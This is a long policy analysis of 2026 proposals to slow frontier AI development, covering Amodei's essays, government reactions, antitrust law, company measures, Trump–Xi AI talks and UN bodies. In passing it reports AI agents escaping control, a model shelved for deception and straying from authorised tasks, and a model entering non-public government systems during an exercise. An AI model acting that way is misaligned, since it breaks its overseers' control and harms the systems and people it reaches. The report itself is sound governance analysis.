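Four days later Anthropic's chief executive responded with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of agents could do when it pursued the wrong goal. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could hijack enough computers to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

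Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show deception and other dangerous behaviour, so he believes that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

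1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts, such as the testing group METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
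3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed, and said in an interview released that day that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

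Amodei described several possible agreements with China, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) ranks by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the only one of the three that would directly slow development. Amodei compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. However, missiles are easier to count than AI progress is to measure. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht points out that the industry hasn't agreed on how to define a slower pace, whether by a model's abilities, by compute or by the share of resources a company spends on new systems.

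The first two steps can't provide the year or two that Amodei wants. He accepts that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Current estimates put that lead at three to eight months. Suppose it is six months, and American developers work at half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed. China catches up after twelve months, in which the Americans make six months' progress. The slowdown has gained them six months, the same as if they had stopped completely until China caught up.

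Amodei therefore wants the United States to keep its restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, which might widen the lead, while it asks China to cooperate.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A shared limit on the pace of development would help the leading company by making it harder for rivals to catch up. But Musk supported the plan even though his company, which trails the three leaders, would lose from such a limit.

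### Washington says no

Trump answered on Sunday that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Some members of Congress begged Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, to keep the chamber in session and act on AI before the midterm elections seven weeks later. Johnson rejected a pause, warning that the country would lose its edge over China, Al Jazeera reported on 15 September.

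David Sacks, a former Trump official, had a different objection. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture is when an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. The challenge was partly fair, since any company can delay its own training run, but a company that slows down alone mostly gives up its place to its rivals. Amodei's second step was meant to prevent that.

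That step needs the US government, which Leicht expects would have to remove legal barriers to coordination, write the industry's agreement into law so that no company could back out, and then take it to other governments. Trump showed no interest in doing this.

His tone softened in early November, when he said that he didn't "mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The White House accord that six companies signed in late September supports something like Amodei's first step by calling for outside evaluators, but it sets no limit on speed.

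Investors didn't welcome the idea either. AI shares plunged on the Monday after the essay, the Associated Press reported.

### Brussels offers to help

In her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 16 September, von der Leyen warned that AI could enable hacking on an unprecedented scale and that self-improving models were a growing danger. She pointed out that the heads of the leading companies were asking to slow down. Soares and Jahangir quote her as saying, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

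She promised to bring the main frontier laboratories together to discuss how Europe could support what the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) calls "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". She also promised to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries on testing models, verification and early warning. This cooperation could be useful even if the laboratories never slow down, because the EU has few people who can test frontier models and Britain's AI Security Institute has been testing them since 2023.

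As of early December there was no public sign that the meeting with the laboratories had taken place. By then the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions under the AI Act about their escaped agents. A company under investigation may be less willing to speak freely about what goes wrong in its laboratories.

Members of the European Parliament gave the speech a mixed response. Sceptics noted that most leading developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). They have a point, since the Commission can keep a model off the European market but can't slow its training, and von der Leyen offered to support the industry's own efforts. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed her directness but said Brussels still had no clear red lines and no plan for a system that nobody could show to be under human control.

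Other critics disliked where the idea came from. Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, complained that the speech copied Amodei's language "almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission was pushing to loosen the EU's digital rules. The Parliament and the member states had just postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the Commission had proposed, but not its rules for frontier models.

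The planned talks might also leave out Chinese labs. The Commission's list refers to the "main frontier labs", which could include Moonshot or DeepSeek, but Soares and Jahangir describe the plan as a meeting of leading American labs. Europe could be a useful place for American and Chinese labs to meet, because Chinese companies may find it easier to accept an invitation from Brussels than from Washington.

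### Beijing hears containment

Amodei wrote in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger for the United States and the world". Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, answered at a press conference on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026).

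The timing made agreement less likely. A few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a monopoly on AI.

Beijing had reason to object to the essay itself, because China would be slowing down while in second place and while the United States still decided how many chips it could buy. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to compute. Amodei could answer that he asked for a speed limit on both countries and that the chip controls are only there to protect the United States until China agrees to one. But he didn't offer to lift the controls if China agreed, and in November he still wanted the United States to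 be "holding the line" on them.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He concludes that the United States should be ready to threaten cuts in trade to get a mutual agreement. The threat might bring China to negotiate, since both governments have traded away restrictions before. It would also confirm what *Global Times* had said about American motives.

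Chinese laboratories showed no sign of joining the American call to slow down. Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was changing their mind in the same way. Six weeks after the essay, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and soon published the model's weights. The release is only indirect evidence of what Moonshot's researchers think about the risks, because a Chinese executive who publicly backed Amodei would have contradicted the foreign ministry.

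Chinese officials do have other worries about AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign and domestic intelligence agency, had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. *The Guardian* reported that the minister also warned of a threat to Communist Party rule, so part of the worry may be about political control. Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, thinks the September reply reflected the rivalry with the United States and may not last. He thinks China's position could change if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. An incident at a Chinese laboratory like the one at Hugging Face would probably do more to change that position than another American essay.

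### The antitrust obstacle

American companies that agree with each other to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to release better products more slowly resembles a cartel's promise to limit production. Customers who prove such an agreement can collect three times their losses. A good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court ruled that nobody can justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

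On 18 September 2026, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the executives' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. The case looks weak if the public statements are the only evidence, because a court will want facts that point to an agreement. Mok wrote that the Saturday posts "almost seem coordinated", but executives who share a fear might well say similar things on the same day. The law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule. The companies would take a much bigger legal risk if they privately negotiated a limit on how fast they develop AI.

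Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before it worked on safety. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI can let in evaluators on its own, as it has said it will, but companies need legal protection to jointly limit the rate of progress.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers to the question. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know which talks officials consider lawful, though a customer could still sue. The Defense Production Act goes further by letting a president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and giving the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 for medical supplies,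 and a president could try to use it again to support a slowdown. Leicht also raises the possibility that a president who didn't want a slowdown could use antitrust law against the companies.

Without such cover, the safest course for each company is to slow down alone, which achieves the least.

### What the companies did alone

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In late September its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and OpenAI shelved it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the problems included more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Amodei announced Anthropic's measures on 30 November, alongside his second essay.

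| Measure | What it holds back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A release | Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining its next model | A training run | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |
| Anthropic stops general release of new frontier models | Releases | Until its filters against misuse improve |
| Anthropic waits before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Use inside the company | 14 days for each model |

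The last measure is the shortest, but it targets recursive self-improvement most directly because it delays the use of a new model in building the next one. If Anthropic finished a frontier model every three months, its researchers would be without the newest one about 15 percent of the time. They could still use the previous model, so the loss would be smaller than that.

Amodei said that Anthropic postponed the training run to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled how far the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities. Their median estimate was two to three days, or about 6 percent of the postponement.

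An estimate this small is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and OpenAI and Google haven't promised to wait, so dangerous capabilities could appear at one of those two companies first. If all three companies had stopped large training runs for six weeks, the delay would probably have been much longer, though still less than six weeks. Anthropic might also use the time to make its own next model safer, which could be worthwhile even if frontier AI development hardly slows.

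Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Race models help explain why a company would do this, since a promise to stop alone can give the lead to a less careful rival. As a result, Anthropic now decides case by case whether to wait, and can change its mind.

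On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they may not agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The postponed training run, announced twelve days later, addresses part of the criticism.

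### From pacing to a conditional pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress for a law with five elements. Three concern risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. California's SB 53 already requires some of the risk assessments. The other two would slow development itself: a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a broader duty to pace the frontier. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators, so Amodei's first step was partly in place.

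In the essay, Amodei also rejects a halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His third reason is the most doubtful, because Hubinger admitted in September that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

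Six days later, in a post on 6 December, Amodei allowed for a pause, but wrote that the United States should stop only as part of a global one that included China. He thought the chance of China joining was "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei also wants other countries to be able to verify the pause. Together, the two statements suggest that he objects mainly to a pause that China could ignore.

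## The Trump–Xi talks of 2026

The global pause that Amodei described would need an agreement between the American and Chinese governments. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and plan to meet again in mid-December. They agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to American officials, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. These agreements do not commit either country to build AI more slowly.

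The two governments had talked about AI before. In May 2024 their officials met in Geneva, where the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Joe Biden left office. In November 2024, in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It covers the military use of AI and does not restrict AI development.

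### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry gave no date or agenda. American officials put business first in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (The White House, 2026).

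Both governments said they wanted a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that they meant different things by it. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, later said that a fair relationship meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). The Trump administration, however, openly wants to stay ahead in AI. A slowdown would have to settle this disagreement over whether either country should seek an advantage.

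Fudan University thought the meeting had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, was less impressed because nobody had signed anything. The two views are compatible, since the meeting produced a promise to talk.

### Washington in September

On 20 September Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York to prepare for Xi's state visit. They mainly discussed trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI below the headline, which does not specify a topic. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

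On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too. Hours later Xi stood next to him at the White House and said that AI development should always stay under human control. Xi sounded more cooperative, but he didn't publicly ask for a cap or a pause, so Trump may have described China's position more accurately than the difference in tone suggests.

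The governments published the results separately, the United States in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
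| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Direct channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". For now the two names cover the same technology. But if the two countries later agreed to limit "super intelligence", one could apply the limit to every chatbot and the other only to systems far beyond human ability, which nobody has built yet.

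Officials also described the talks differently afterwards. Wang said the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Kratsios would probably consider a joint limit on training to be global governance, so at least one senior American official had already ruled out the result that supporters of a slowdown hope for.

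### What the incident channel can do

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". But two months after it was first proposed, the channel was still mostly an idea. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what counts as an incident or what either side must do after a warning.

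These details would matter in an emergency. In June 2026, during an exercise at OpenAI, one of the company's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, security staff there would have seen an intrusion from an American company and might have taken it for espionage or preparation for an attack.

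A quick call from Washington could correct that mistake, but only if OpenAI noticed the intrusion and told the US government, which no general federal AI law requires it to do. California's 15-day reports go to a state office, not to Washington. An American official would then have to decide that the intrusion was serious enough to admit to a rival, and a Chinese official would have to answer the call and believe that it was an accident.

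Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no common understanding of how to respond. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The agreement defined which events required a message over their hotline. An AI incident is harder to define than a nuclear accident, and it usually begins inside a private company.

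OpenAI could keep training its model throughout. The channel might still slow development a little, because a government that has to explain an escaped model to its rival has a reason to make the company improve containment before the next test. But neither government has promised to require this.

### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention such an exchange. A week after Bessent's remarks, the governments still had not announced a date for it.

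There is no clear public evidence that the exchange took place. Reuters and Xinhua reported that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but they didn't mention a separate meeting of officials. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, which would satisfy both September texts. It would be a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists, because the two presidents are unlikely to have discussed technical details such as test procedures.

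Testing is the topic in the talks most closely related to the speed of development. If American and Chinese companies had to pass similar tests, each government could hold back a model that failed and worry less that the other country would release a similar one. However, Bessent spoke only of exchanging practices, and each government could learn how the other tests models without changing its own practices.

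### Shenzhen in November

After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on the value of at least "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, so the phrase doesn't refer to any published rule. He may have been loosely describing the military understanding that Bessent announced the next day, though neither man made that connection.

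In a single interview, AsiaOne reported, Bessent described the understanding in two slightly different ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a commander ordered an air campaign and an AI system then picked each target by itself, that would break the first version but not the second, because a human launched the operation.

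Either version covers more than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "control". An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

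The Chinese account doesn't mention it. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), an article for Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xi's wish is broader than Bessent's because it isn't limited to armies, but Xinhua presents it as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the leaders. The article also reports that Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

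The omission doesn't prove that Chinese officials dispute Bessent's version, because their summary also left out the trade truce and chip controls, as AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) pointed out. But until the Chinese government confirms the understanding, American officials will find it hard to accuse China of breaking it. Even if confirmed, the understanding would restrict how armed forces use AI but not how fast companies develop it.

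Trump took quite a different position in his speech that day to the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen, opposing "any form of robust regulation". He did acknowledge that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, Bloomberg reported. He opposed regulation because it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

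Trump can consistently want minimum guardrails and oppose robust regulation. His position could allow a warning channel, a rule for generals and perhaps a ban on helping terrorists make weapons. A cap on training compute or Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement would conflict with it, because either would need strong rules to work. The APEC speech is therefore better evidence of what Trump would refuse than the NBC interview is of what he would accept.

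### Miami in December

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the Miami summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies. They have unfinished business on tariffs and the trade truce, which will leave less time for AI. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that he didn't expect "very big progress" and thought stability would be enough.

A modest success on AI in Miami would be a short joint text that names the officials who run the incident channel and lists a few events that each side must report. The text could also repeat the military understanding in words that both governments publish. These steps would not slow AI development, but they would be easy to check and would show whether the talks are making progress.

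### Do channels come before limits?

Few observers expected the two leaders to agree on a slowdown. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The Atlantic Council headlined its 2026 article "Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI ..."

Optimists argue that governments have to build channels before they can agree on limits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthrough in September, but cites analysts who think the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information. After a year of such exchanges, officials would at least know whom to contact about harder issues. Trump's position also shifted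 in eight weeks, from leaving AI exactly where it was to accepting some kind of guardrail.

The Cold War gives this argument some support. In June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But they didn't limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and by then the Soviet warhead stockpile had roughly tripled. If Amodei is even roughly right that AI agents could take over the internet within a year, a nine-year wait between a hotline and a limit would be far too long.

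Sceptics think the talks may never lead to limits. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, told Reuters that the summits had achieved Xi's goal, "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Shen, from the other side, said China had learned to keep its promises "step by step", which gives it something to hold back if American policy hardens. American policy did harden on the day the leaders met, when the new rule on rented chips took effect.

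Past channels have also failed when they were needed. The Geneva talks had no second round. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The two militaries evidently still saw a gap in crisis communication in September 2026, when they agreed to conclude a memorandum on it "as soon as possible".

The optimists are right that the two governments must agree on what counts as an incident before they can agree on how to inspect a data centre. So far, though, the optimists have little evidence beyond the fact that the talks exist. The sceptics' evidence is stronger for now, but most of it comes from disputes in which neither side feared an accident at home. An incident that frightened both governments might lead them to staff the channel within days.

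### What Europe's absence means

The European Union is not part of the dialogue or the incident channel. If an American model escaped and reached computers in both China and Germany, Chinese officials might get a warning through the channel, while European officials would depend on the company's report under the AI Act or on a separate call from Washington.

Yet the EU already has some of what the channel lacks. Its reporting rules for frontier models set deadlines, and the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes events that cause a death or seriously disrupt critical infrastructure. American and Chinese officials could borrow the definition without inviting the EU to join the channel, although Trump's officials would probably not want to acknowledge its source.

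When a reporter asked on 28 September whether China's dialogue with the United States was enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A UN process would give European governments a voice, but the Trump administration doesn't want the UN to govern AI.

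Europe's absence would do little harm in a slowdown of a few months and might even help, since two governments can agree faster than twenty-nine. It would matter more if the deal included ASML's machines, which need Dutch export licences. It would matter most in a slowdown of several years, because Europe's gigafactories could open in that time, and the United States and China would want European governments to accept limits that those governments had not helped write.

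## Summits and United Nations bodies that include all three

The European Union is not part of the Trump–Xi talks, but it sits with China and the United States at the international AI summits and in the United Nations (UN) bodies on AI. All three powers signed the main text at only two of the four summits held since 2023, Bletchley Park and New Delhi. Neither text commits anyone to build AI more slowly.

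### What governments signed at the summits

| Summit | Who signed the main text | Strongest commitment by governments |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the US | To identify shared risks and study them together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | To work towards shared thresholds for severe risks |
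| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and the EU but not the US | To make AI open, inclusive, ethical and safe |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations, including all three | To cooperate voluntarily, for example by pooling research capacity |

The Bletchley text contains the most direct warning, with China, the EU and the United States all accepting that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Six months later, ministers in Seoul wanted to define how much risk from a model would be too much, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. Chinese officials attended the Seoul meeting but didn't sign the ministers' statement.

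The French hosts gave more attention to investment, open models and energy use, and the Paris text set no thresholds. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* reports that the Paris text had 61 signatories. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

At the Seoul summit, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. This is the only promise to stop that companies from all three places have made. Each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can enforce the promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if other developers didn't, which is hard to reconcile with what it promised in Seoul.

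That same month, all three signed again in New Delhi. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), which probably explains why so many governments agreed to it. The White House science adviser told delegates at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and complained of "risk-focused obsessions" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). His government still endorsed the declaration because it was voluntary and didn't conflict with his remarks.

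### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI, and an annual Global Dialogue where governments discuss it. The panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Two are American, two are Chinese and ten come from EU countries.

The US government opposed the panel and forced a vote on the members' appointment in February 2026, which it lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting with it. Its allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The American representative called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records.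 China's representative wanted the panel to concentrate on capacity-building, or helping poorer countries get the skills, data and computing power to use AI and develop their own.

Parts of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) could be used to argue for a slowdown. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and it found evidence that some already don't. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for clear proof of a danger may get it too late to act. But these findings support a slowdown only if its drawbacks would be smaller than the danger, and the panel didn't try to compare the two.

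The panel makes no policy recommendations. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, thought these would politicise its work. The General Assembly also barred it from studying military AI. That excludes much of what drives the race, because American and Chinese officials fear each other's use of AI for war and espionage at least as much as its civilian use.

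### What Geneva produced

The first full session of the Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The session ended with a summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who saw governments converging on four points, none of which would restrict AI developers. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them: AI has great promise if countries weigh the risks, narrowing the divide between rich and poor countries requires investment, human rights and children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone.

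The consultations before the session, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, help explain why. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Most UN member countries have no frontier AI developer, and their governments worry about getting too little AI.

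These governments might still accept some kinds of slowdown. A cap on only the largest training runs would give Kenya or Brazil time to catch up. A slowdown that restricted chip sales to everyone would lock in the lead of American and Chinese companies, and most of the General Assembly would probably oppose it.

The United States took part in Geneva at a low level, sending a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and growth. The EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised a third.

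### China's new organisation

Ten days after the Geneva session began, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. Neither the United States nor any EU member signed.

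The agreement creates a council, which makes decisions and can admit observers, and a secretariat, which carries out the council's decisions (SESEC, 2026, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*). WAICO is outside the UN system, though UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. WAICO's stated aim is for AI to be beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

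So far, the programme is about spreading AI. Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres with South-East Asia and the African Union. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference for the Asia Society, thinks China intends WAICO to compete with the UN's work on AI by setting standards before the UN produces anything binding. But he also finds its work closely matches the aims of a fund for skills, data and affordable computing that Guterres wants the UN to set up. He recommends that Western governments engage with WAICO, perhaps as observers.

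Neither the United States nor the EU appears to have published a formal position on WAICO, so the best guide to their views is what they have joined instead. In June 2026 the EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and rare earths. At Pax Silica's summit that month, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement favouring AI growth. Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica. Experts at a meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues called WAICO "more of an optics exercise", and several also doubted that Pax Silica had much to offer.

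For now, Pax Silica's members are using it to build AI faster. If they ever wanted a slowdown, it would be more useful for that than WAICO, because they include the countries that make lithography machines and memory chips.

### Safety institutes and a shared body of evidence

The most technical cooperation is between government institutes that test AI. Ten members formed a network in 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. American officials reject global governance of AI but have stayed in the network.

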